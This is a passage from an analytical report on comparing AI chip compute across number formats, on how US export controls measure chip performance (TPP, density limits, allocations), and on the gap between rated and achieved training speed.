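The speed ratio between two chips can also be nearly the same at 8 and 4 bits but different at 6. According to AMD's specifications, the MI355X runs FP6 at the same speed as FP4, while the B200 runs FP6 at the same speed as FP8. The MI355X is 12% faster than the B200 at FP8 and FP4, but 2.2 times as fast at FP6. This matters little in practice because few fleets run mainly on 6-bit numbers, but it shows that bit length alone can't predict an exchange rate.

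### FP8 and INT8

FP8 and INT8 both use eight bits per number, but they space their values differently. INT8 represents the evenly spaced whole numbers from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a scaling factor to fit the range of the data. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and farther apart at larger magnitudes. The E4M3 version of FP8 has four exponent bits and three for the digits, so neighboring values are 0.125 apart just above 1 and 32 apart just above 256. E5M2 has five exponent bits and two for the digits, which gives it a wider range but less precision.

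Suppose a block of data contains the numbers 0.3 and 100. To fit 100, the INT8 scaling factor must be at least 100 ÷ 127, or about 0.79 per step. At that scale, INT8 stores 100 exactly but rounds 0.3 to zero. E4M3, an FP8 format, stores 0.3 as 0.3125 and rounds 100 to 96 or 104. INT8 is more accurate for numbers of similar size, while FP8 is better at preserving small numbers alongside large ones. Training often produces numbers of very different sizes, so FP8 is usually easier to train with. INT8 has mostly been used for inference, where developers can choose suitable scaling factors in advance.

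Epoch AI accepts either format as a chip's 8-bit rating. The choice makes no difference for an H100, B200 or MI355X, which run both at the same speed. It matters a great deal for other chips:

| Chip | H100e by FP8 rating | H100e by INT8 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2.27 | 0.1 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.84 | 0.13 |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | no FP8 mode | 0.79 |

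Counting each chip's faster 8-bit format favors chips that are fast in only one. A B300 is counted at its full FP8 speed despite being very slow at INT8, and a TPU v6e can be counted at its full INT8 speed even though it gains no speed from FP8.

Google gives the v6e the same rating for 16-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Google Cloud lists a separate INT8 rating of 1,836 trillion operations per second. Ironwood was the first TPU to support FP8, according to xpu.pub. Older TPUs probably have to convert FP8 numbers to BF16 before multiplying them, which would explain the identical ratings. A StorageReview specification table lists INT8 and FP8 in a single row, with 1,836 trillion for the v6e, twice Google's FP8 figure.

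The distinction also changes how fast Google's chips appear to have improved. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* compares the largest TPU v5p system, at 8.22 exaflops in INT8, with the largest Ironwood system, at 42.52 exaflops in FP8, and finds a 5.17-fold gain. The gain is more than tenfold if the older chips are measured by the FP8 rating in Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*. The smaller figure better describes the gain for an owner whose software can use INT8 on the v5p.

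Vahdat and Lohmeyer, in *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, quote a Salesforce researcher who was training models on the v5p and planned to use its INT8 support to speed up the work. Huawei's engineers have also run a large language model mostly in INT8 on the 910C. Counting INT8 therefore seems reasonable for chips without fast FP8, provided the figure is labeled. For a buyer who needs FP8, the lower value is more appropriate.

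### Which formats AI developers use

Companies rarely disclose which formats they train in. To measure how quickly new formats spread, Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search technical reports and published code. The search identified the training format of 272 of 837 notable AI models released between 2008 and 2025. The researchers checked the method against 194 hand-labeled cases and found eight errors.

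FP16 and BF16 each began to catch on within two years, and each was used in about half of new models by around the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could become the standard for training by about 2028. The researchers expected that 4-bit training might come next, although keeping it stable was still difficult.

This forecast doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's decision to use 8-bit ratings already, because FP8 could account for a large share of training compute well before most new models use it. The study counts models, while H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, much of which a few companies own. Models that adopted a new format early tended to be in the top 10% by training compute for their year. The study also couldn't identify the formats of many recent high-profile models.

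DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with most matrix multiplications in FP8 and the more sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits, according to its technical report. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues wrote that training seemed to be moving to 8 bits, but that they could not tell when the practice had become widespread.

Four-bit formats have been easier to adopt for inference. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in MXFP4. In its projections for Rubin servers, NVIDIA assumes that both the Rubin and older B200 servers run the Chinese model Kimi K2-Thinking in NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format.

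Storing weights in 4 bits doesn't require 4-bit arithmetic, because a chip can expand the weights to 8 or 16 bits just before multiplying them. For example, NVIDIA quotes a price for running the larger gpt-oss model on H100s, which have no 4-bit mode. The smaller weights give the H100s less data to move but don't change their peak arithmetic speed. The popularity of 4-bit models is therefore weaker evidence for using FP4 ratings than it may appear.

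There is less public evidence about 4-bit training. IFP wrote before 2026 that no developer had yet demonstrably used Blackwell's low-precision features at scale, though some might start that year. Chip makers are preparing for 4-bit training. Nvidia lists a separate FP4 rating for training on Rubin, and *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the TPU 8t, a new chip for training large models whose FP4 mode doubles its matrix throughput. These products are evidence of what their designers expect customers to want, but not of how customers use the chips they already have.

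### One fleet in three formats

Suppose an owner has 100,000 each of the H100, B300, TPU v6e and Trainium3. The table converts this fleet to H100-equivalents using 16-bit, FP8 and FP4 ratings. The last column uses the FP8 rating for chips without an FP4 mode, including the reference H100.

| 100,000 of each chip | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at FP8 | H100e at FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
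| Nvidia B300 | 227,000 | 227,000 | 682,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 93,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 68,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| Whole fleet | about 490,000 | about 500,000 | about 960,000 |

The fleet's total barely changes between 16 bits and FP8, because Trainium3's gain offsets the TPU's loss. It nearly doubles at FP4, and the whole increase comes from the B300s, whose share of capacity rises from 45% to 71%. Counting the TPUs at their INT8 speed would add 46,000 H100e to the FP8 total.

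Owners with only one type of chip don't benefit from this averaging. If one company had only the TPUs and another only the Trainium3s, the TPU owner would have 37% more compute at 16 bits, but the Trainium3 owner would have 2.7 times as much at FP8. The format also determines whether a B300 fleet has more compute than an equally large MI355X fleet. AMD's MI355X is 12% faster at FP8, and Nvidia's B300 is 34% faster at FP4.

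### Choosing a format

Analysts can use one format for every chip, use each chip's fastest format, or use the format in which the owner's software actually runs.

A single format is the easiest to apply and check. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit ratings for their trends in AI supercomputers, partly because 92% of the systems in their analysis supported 16-bit arithmetic. They acknowledged that this hid what companies had gained by moving to shorter formats. An 8-bit standard has the same problem with 4-bit arithmetic, since a B300 counts for no more than a B200 under it.

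Chip makers may also stop advertising ratings in the chosen format. Gupta and Mugazambi give only FP4 speeds for Google's two newest chips: 12.6 quadrillion operations per second for the TPU 8t and 10.1 quadrillion for the inference-oriented TPU 8i. If the 8t is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, its 8-bit rating should be about 6.3 quadrillion, or 3.2 H100e. Dividing its FP4 speed by the H100's 8-bit rating would give 6.4 H100e.

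The 8i is harder to convert. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports up to 11.6 exaflops at FP8 for a system of 1,152 chips. That is 10.1 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip, the same as Google's FP4 figure. Either the 8i is equally fast in both formats or one of the labels is wrong. If both labels are right, the 8i equals 5.1 H100e and is about 60% faster than the 8t at 8 bits, though it is slower at 4 bits.

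Rating each chip in its fastest format avoids penalizing a design for being weak in a format its owner may never need, but it also counts speed in formats that nobody uses. Pilz and colleagues decided against this method for their main trends because many chips supported 8-bit arithmetic before developers trained with it, so systems from the early 2020s would have looked more powerful than they were in practice. The method also mixes hardware improvements with changes of format. Replacing H100s with the same number of B300s multiplies a fleet's capacity by 2.3 at either 16 or 8 bits, but by 6.8 if each chip is rated in its fastest format.

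The choice made little difference to the overall trend in their data. They used the fastest available format to decide which systems were large enough to include, which is sensible because a screening rule should avoid excluding a system that is powerful in only one format.

The format that the workload uses is the best guide to what a fleet can do for a particular owner. It requires knowing how much of the work runs in each format, because even a small share of slower operations can have a large effect. If a training run does a fraction *s* of its operations in 16 bits and the rest in FP8, its average speed at peak is:

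average speed = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) ÷ FP8 speed + s ÷ 16-bit speed]

With 10% of operations in 16 bits, this gives about 1,800 trillion operations per second for an H100 and 1,970 trillion for a Trainium3. The Trainium3 then counts as 1.10 H100e instead of 1.27. At 18%, the two chips are equally fast, and beyond that the H100 is faster. A B200 counts as 2.27 H100e for any mixture, because it speeds up by the same factor as the H100.

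Outsiders rarely know these shares for any company. A fleet's measured size would also change whenever its owner updated its software or switched from training to inference, even if it bought no chips. Adding up fleets measured in different formats would combine operations that aren't equivalent.

Measuring performance on a defined task avoids some of these problems, but the result applies only to that task. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. Peak 8-bit ratings therefore left out much of the growth in chips' capacity to run AI agents, although number formats may not explain all of the difference.

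For totals across many owners, a fixed 8-bit rating still seems the most practical choice, since the data exist for most chips and outsiders can reproduce the calculation. The figures would be more informative if analysts marked the chips they had counted at INT8 and added an FP4 total for fleets with many B300s, Rubins or eighth-generation TPUs. For a fleet of B300s, the FP4 total would be three times the 8-bit total.

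## Units written into law: total processing performance and cluster thresholds

US export rules avoid choosing a single number format by multiplying a chip's speed in each format by the number of bits in each operation. The result is the chip's total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule by the Commerce Department agency that controls exports:

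TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length of the inputs

The factor of 2 matches the way data sheets count operations, so an exporter can simply multiply the rated speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. The H100 gets the same score in both of its main AI formats:

- 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, which cancels out its doubled speed. Only dense ratings count. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score is its TPP. The table lists the TPP calculated from the ratings in the previous section.

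| Chip | 16-bit score | 8-bit score | 4-bit score | TPP | TPP ÷ H100's TPP | H100e at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | – | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 2,200 | – | 4,400 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 10,736 | 20,136 | 10,068 | 20,136 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
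| Nvidia B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 2.27 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 8.84 | 8.84 |

For most of these chips, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives the same result as the usual 8-bit conversion. TPP gives a higher result for the B300 because it is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and for the TPU v4 because it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

Because TPP is the highest score across formats, a format that hardly anyone uses can determine it. AMD's MI355X is as fast at 6 bits as at 4, so its TPP is about 60,400 (10,066 × 6), 50% higher than its score at 16, 8 or 4 bits. AMD could cut the chip's legal score by a third by limiting its 6-bit speed, without affecting most customers.

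An earlier version of the measure, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was harder to apply. It used the longest bit length of any input or output, but AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits. A literal reading would count each 8-bit operation as 32 bits, so a chip would reach a score of 4,800 at 150 trillion operations per second, whereas the rule's own example gave 600 trillion. After companies complained that the calculation was unclear, the Bureau based the 2023 definition on the inputs alone.

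### From interconnect speed to performance density

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. The A100 only just met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 exceeded both by a wide margin.

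Since the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that met only one. It introduced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same AI arithmetic speed as the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips. Those links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the interconnect limit.

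Neither TPP nor H100-equivalents register this change. A fleet of 100,000 H800s has the same TPP as 100,000 H100s and counts as 100,000 H100e.

The chips were still useful for training despite their slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that some chips not covered by the original limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

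The 2023 rule therefore dropped the interconnect condition. One of its replies to public comments says the condition remains, but the new legal text doesn't include it, and a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security confirms the removal. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a license, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

The rule also added limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimeters. For data center chips going to China, the limits were:

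| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to the government |

Without a density limit, a company could sell the same computing power in smaller pieces. An H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 19.4. Each of four chips with a quarter of the H100's circuits would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but the same density as the H100.

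A company can still lower a chip's density, but only by wasting silicon. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need a density below 1.6 to be sold without a license or notice. That takes more than 2,900 square millimeters of silicon, about 3.6 times the area of an H100's die. Adding cheap dies with older, planar transistors wouldn't help, because only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward the area.

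Nvidia's H20 nevertheless falls just below the new limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against a limit of 2,400 and a performance density of about 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

### A cluster threshold without a number format

TPP measures one chip, but Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold for whole clusters and required companies to report those above it. The threshold applies to machines in a single data center, connected at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI" (Federal Register, 2023). This wording doesn't specify a number format or whether to use dense or sparse ratings.

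The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold therefore depends on the reading:

| Rating used | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse 8-bit | 3,958 | about 25,000 |
| Dense 8-bit | 1,979 | about 50,000 |
| Dense 16-bit | 989.5 | about 100,000 |

A company with 60,000 H100s in one data center would have been above the threshold by either 8-bit rating but well below it by the dense 16-bit rating. The very largest clusters, such as Colossus at 2 × 10²⁰ dense 16-bit operations per second, were above the threshold whichever rating was used.

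The range is wider for newer chips. Reaching 10²⁰ takes 25,000 Rubins at their dense 16-bit rating, but only 2,000 at their sparse 4-bit rating for inference. The words "for training AI" are a good reason to reject the inference rating. At the dense 4-bit rating, it takes about 2,900 chips, which would fit in 40 racks.

Stating the threshold in TPP would have removed most of the ambiguity. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second is 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H100s, whether a company uses the chip's 16-bit or 8-bit rating. The drafters would still have had to choose between 1.6 billion TPP and 800 million, the figure for 8-bit operations.

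A related clause on models that could assist cyberattacks combined the cluster threshold with a training total of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to perform that many operations at peak speed, and 29 days at 40% of peak.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### National allocations in TPP

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which limited how much AI compute most countries could import. Companies from 18 close partners of the United States, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could generally buy advanced chips without a license. For China and other countries under US arms embargoes, officials would presume that they should refuse a license. Every other country, including India, Poland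 and Switzerland, received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* likewise equates the allocation with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A country could double its allocation by giving the US government security assurances. The allocation of 790 million TPP is also almost exactly the executive order's cluster threshold at dense 8-bit ratings.

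The rule's other quantities convert in the same way:

| Provision | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Approved data center company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Approved data center company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | about 320,000 |

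All of these are close to round numbers of H100s, so officials probably started with a number of H100s and multiplied. Purchases under the company limits did not count against the host country's allocation once the company had gained approved status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The country figure therefore did not cap the total AI compute a country could have.

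A fixed allocation in TPP covers fewer chips as the chips improve. The country allocation of 790 million TPP would have covered about 14,600 B300s or 5,600 Rubins. One 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubins has 5.6 billion TPP, which is seven times that allocation and more than the 2027 limit for an approved company.

The choice of chip would also have affected how much 8-bit compute a country could import. An allocation used for H100s or Rubins would have provided about 50,000 H100e, but only about 33,000 if used for B300s, because their TPP reflects their higher 4-bit speed.

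Measuring compute in TPP could even have determined whether a company complied with the rule. Under one form of approval, companies could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any single country outside the group of close partners. Suppose a company had 100,000 H100s at home and 3,000 B300s in India. The Indian site would have 9.3% of the company's TPP, which is over the limit, but only 6.4% of its 8-bit compute.

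None of these limits took practical effect. The Commerce Department announced on May 12, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. That was three days before most of the requirements would have become binding. The rule's text apparently stayed in the regulations for some time, because a January 2026 rule amends a paragraph from the diffusion rule.

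At least one treaty proposal uses H100-equivalents by name, unlike these US rules. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would require governments to keep clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers, but a single server with eight B300s, at about 18 H100e, would exceed the threshold.

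### H200 sales to China and joint limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider license applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case from January 15, 2026, instead of presuming that they should refuse them. The H200 still needs a license because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

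*BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data center services company Introl, compares two qualifying chips with these limits. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1% of the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The rule names both chips as examples, so officials probably set the limits to admit them.

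The bandwidth limit covers a difference that TPP doesn't measure. An H200 and an H100 have the same TPP, but the H200 can move over 40% more data to and from memory each second. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently.

The rule also caps the total TPP of a product that a company exports to China at 50% of the total TPP of that product it has shipped to US customers. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so the company can export at most one chip to China for every two it has shipped to US customers. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could receive 500,000. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the diffusion rule would have allocated to India. IAPS argues that sales within the 50% limit would still greatly improve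 China's capabilities.

Exporters must also show that the sales won't delay orders from US customers, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to keep military users from gaining remote access.

Any numerical threshold, not just one based on TPP, gives chip designers a target, as the A800 and H800 show. Several limits are harder to design around than one if exceeding any of them triggers the restriction. The 2022 rule had two limits, but Nvidia only had to get below one. The 2026 rule also has two, but a chip has to be below both, so slowing its memory won't help if its arithmetic is too fast.

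The 2026 rule also leaves little reason to design a chip specifically for China. It covers only chips already on sale in the United States when the government issued it, on January 13, 2026 according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). Since the quantity limit depends on US sales, a chip sold only in China would also have an allowance of zero.

Exporters have to disclose a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but there is no upper limit on it. Memory that a chip reaches through its interconnect can count toward that figure instead of toward the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip that relied heavily on such memory could in principle stay under the limit while having more than 6,500 gigabytes per second of total memory bandwidth.

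Additional limits also make rules harder to follow. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that other companies might break it unknowingly or give up lawful sales to be safe. The agency disagreed that so few people could understand it, but simplified the calculation.

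## Rated speed and achieved speed

H100-equivalents and TPP both come from data-sheet ratings, which are upper limits. During training, a large fleet usually does useful arithmetic at less than half its rated speed. The shortfall varies with the chip, the software, the model and the operator, so it affects comparisons too.

Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published enough about its training to trace each loss of speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run in 16-bit arithmetic on up to 16,384 H100s.

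### Measured matrix multiplication

Even a chip that does nothing but multiply large matrices runs below its rated speed. It spends some time moving data, and it slows its clock as it nears its power or temperature limit. Meta's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of midday heat.

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, timed multiplications of the sizes that Meta used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The speeds are in trillions of operations per second:

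| Chip and format | Rated | Measured | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, BF16 | 989.5 | about 720 | 73% |
| Nvidia H100, FP8 | 1,979 | about 1,280 | 65% |
| AMD MI300X, BF16 | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| AMD MI300X, FP8 | about 2,600 | about 990 | 38% |

An MI300X is rated at 1.3 H100s. In these tests it matched only 0.86 H100s at 16 bits and 0.77 at 8 bits, even with a custom software build from AMD's engineers. The public release was slower. Patel and colleagues attributed the gap to the software rather than the chip, so AMD could narrow it without changing the hardware.

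Software also makes a large difference on newer chips. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that 4-bit matrix multiplication on a B300 reached less than a third of the rated speed with one Nvidia library and 48% to 52% with another.

Measured speed also depends on matrix size, so testing many sizes and reporting only the fastest can overstate typical speed. *Posts by Ben Sander*, on AMD's engineering blog, therefore distinguishes "max-achievable FLOPs", the best sustained speed across a range of matrix sizes, from "typical attained FLOPs", an average over a set of sizes chosen before the test.

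*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that INT8 matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 77% to 83% of the peak for one of the chip's two dies. That is a higher share than the H100's 65% at FP8, but the matrices were different and the code was written for Huawei's chip. The result suggests that if the 910C performs poorly in training, most of the loss occurs outside matrix multiplication.

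### Model FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak throughput that goes into arithmetic the model strictly requires, combines the losses within a running training job:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word) for each of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. Two of these operations, a multiplication and an addition, occur in the forward pass, which produces a prediction. The other four occur in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

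Meta's first LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, processed about 380 tokens per second on each A100 during training. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 148 trillion useful operations per second, or 47% of the A100's 16-bit rating of 312 trillion. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates 49.5% for the same run. The difference probably comes from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which the six-operation count leaves out.

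For Llama 3 405B, Meta reported an MFU of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. MFU was 38% in the final stage, which used much longer texts.

Communication and waiting account for much of the gap between these figures and the 73% that Patel and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication alone. A model of this size doesn't fit on one chip, so Meta divided it among many chips, which had to exchange intermediate results constantly. One way of dividing a model is a pipeline, where each group of chips handles some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The last group has nothing to do until the first results arrive, and the first group runs out of work before the last one finishes. The ratio of idle time to working time is:

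idle ÷ working = (P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

P is the number of groups, M is the number of small batches that pass through the pipeline in each training step, and V is the number of separate pieces of the model that each group holds.

Llama 3's pipeline had 16 groups. When Meta doubled the number of GPUs, it kept the total text per step constant, so each copy of the model received 16 sequences instead of 32. If every sequence was its own small batch and each group held eight pieces of the model, idle time would have risen from 6% of working time to 12%, slowing each GPU by about 5%. Measured speed fell 7%, from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, so idle time in the pipeline could explain most of the drop.

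Mixture-of-experts models lose more time to communication. They consist of many specialized subnetworks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. The experts are spread over many chips, and NVIDIA explains that every mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to the experts and collect the results before the next layer can begin. The chips have less arithmetic per token to do while they wait.

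#### Hardware utilization

Chips sometimes do the same arithmetic twice. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. MFU ignores this repeated work, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes it:

HFU = (required FLOP + recomputed FLOP) per second ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Repeating the entire forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, so HFU can be up to a third higher than MFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026) reports an HFU of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2% for the run that trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Llama 3 didn't need this kind of recomputation in the main stage of its training, so its HFU and MFU should be about the same. Comparing PaLM's 57.8% with Llama 3's 41% would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference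 between the two runs.

### Failures and chips outside the run

MFU normally describes a job while it is running, so it leaves out time lost when the job stops. The chips in a large job work in lockstep, and a single failed GPU can force all of them to restart from the last saved state. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or one every 2.8 hours on average. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the rest.

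The share of productive time measures this loss:

productive share = time spent on useful training ÷ total elapsed time

Meta kept the share of time spent training above 90%, largely by automating restarts and saving and reloading the model faster. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* uses "goodput" for the rate of useful work after accounting for time lost to interruptions.

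The last loss is chips that aren't part of the job. Meta's cluster had about 24,600 GPUs, of which the Llama 3 run used at most two-thirds. Multiplying all the steps together gives:

useful FLOP/s = chips owned × share in the job × peak FLOP/s × MFU × productive share

The table splits Llama 3's MFU into two steps, using the matrix multiplication speed that Patel and colleagues measured. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second for each H100 in the cluster.

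| Step | Share kept | Speed per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated speed | – | 989.5 |
| Measured matrix multiplication | 73% | 720 |
| Useful arithmetic while the job runs | 56% | 400 |
| Interruptions (at 90% productive time) | 90% | 360 |
| GPUs outside the job | 67% | 240 |

The run therefore used about 24% of the cluster's rated 16-bit capacity. At that speed, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta had budgeted for the model would take about 75 days. The other third of the GPUs may have been running other jobs, so Meta may have used more than 24% of the cluster's capacity overall.

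MFU already includes the speed lost in matrix multiplication. Multiplying MFU by the share of rated speed measured for matrix multiplication is a common mistake that counts this loss twice.

### MFU at 16 and 8 bits

An MFU figure means little unless the reader knows which peak rating it is based on. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary* lists a test in which 1,024 H100s trained DeepSeek-V3 at 338 trillion useful operations per second each. That speed is 34% of the H100's 16-bit rating and 17% of its 8-bit rating.

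A run can also be faster despite a lower MFU. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports results for training GPT-3 on 128 H100s with software from December 2024. MFU was 54% in BF16 and 39.5% in FP8. Multiplying each MFU by the rated speed for that format gives about 534 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 782 trillion in FP8, so the FP8 run was 46% faster.

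Converting H100-equivalents into training compute requires a rated speed and an MFU for the same numerical precision. A million H100e is rated at 1.98 × 10²¹ operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying that by Llama 3's MFU of about 40% gives 7.9 × 10²⁰, twice what a 16-bit run like Meta's would achieve. An analyst can avoid this error by starting from the 16-bit rating or by using an MFU for 8-bit training.

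### Newer chips

Nvidia publishes training speeds for its own chips on the same models. The table shows its results for release 26.06 of its training software. The last column shows each speed divided by the chip's dense rating for the number format used.

| Model | Chips | Format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 822 | 42% |
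| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 GB200 | FP8 | 2,129 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 2,646 | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 256 GB300 | NVFP4 | 3,575 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200 | MXFP8 | 1,292 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300 | MXFP8 | 1,648 | 33% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16 H100 | FP8 | 203 | 10% |
| Qwen3 30B | 8 GB200 | MXFP8 | 936 | 19% |

A GB200 was as fast as 2.6 H100s on Llama 3.1 405B, close to its rated value of 2.53. It was as fast as 4.6 H100s on Qwen3 30B, a small mixture-of-experts model, but the same release gives a figure of 2.3 for Nemotron 3 Nano, another small model.

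The GB300 has the same 8-bit rating as the GB200 but was 24% faster on Llama and 28% faster on DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* attributes this partly to the GB300's larger memory and higher power limit. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) also found the B300 19% faster than the B200 in one FP8 comparison.

The measured gains from 4-bit training are well below the rated gain. A GB300's dense 4-bit rating is three times its 8-bit rating, but moving from FP8 to NVFP4 made Llama training only 35% faster. With Nemotron 3 Super, the gain from moving from MXFP8 to NVFP4 was 3%. Counting GB300s at their 4-bit rating would therefore considerably overstate the speed they achieve with current training software.

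MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Timing the whole task avoids having to choose which peak FLOP/s to divide by. NVIDIA reports that 512 GB200s trained Llama 3.1 405B at 2.2 times the speed of 512 Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) in round 5.0. In a later round, according to Wccftech, GB300s were more than four times as fast as H100s. That is well above the GB300's rated value of 2.5 H100s, perhaps because the GB300s used 4-bit arithmetic.

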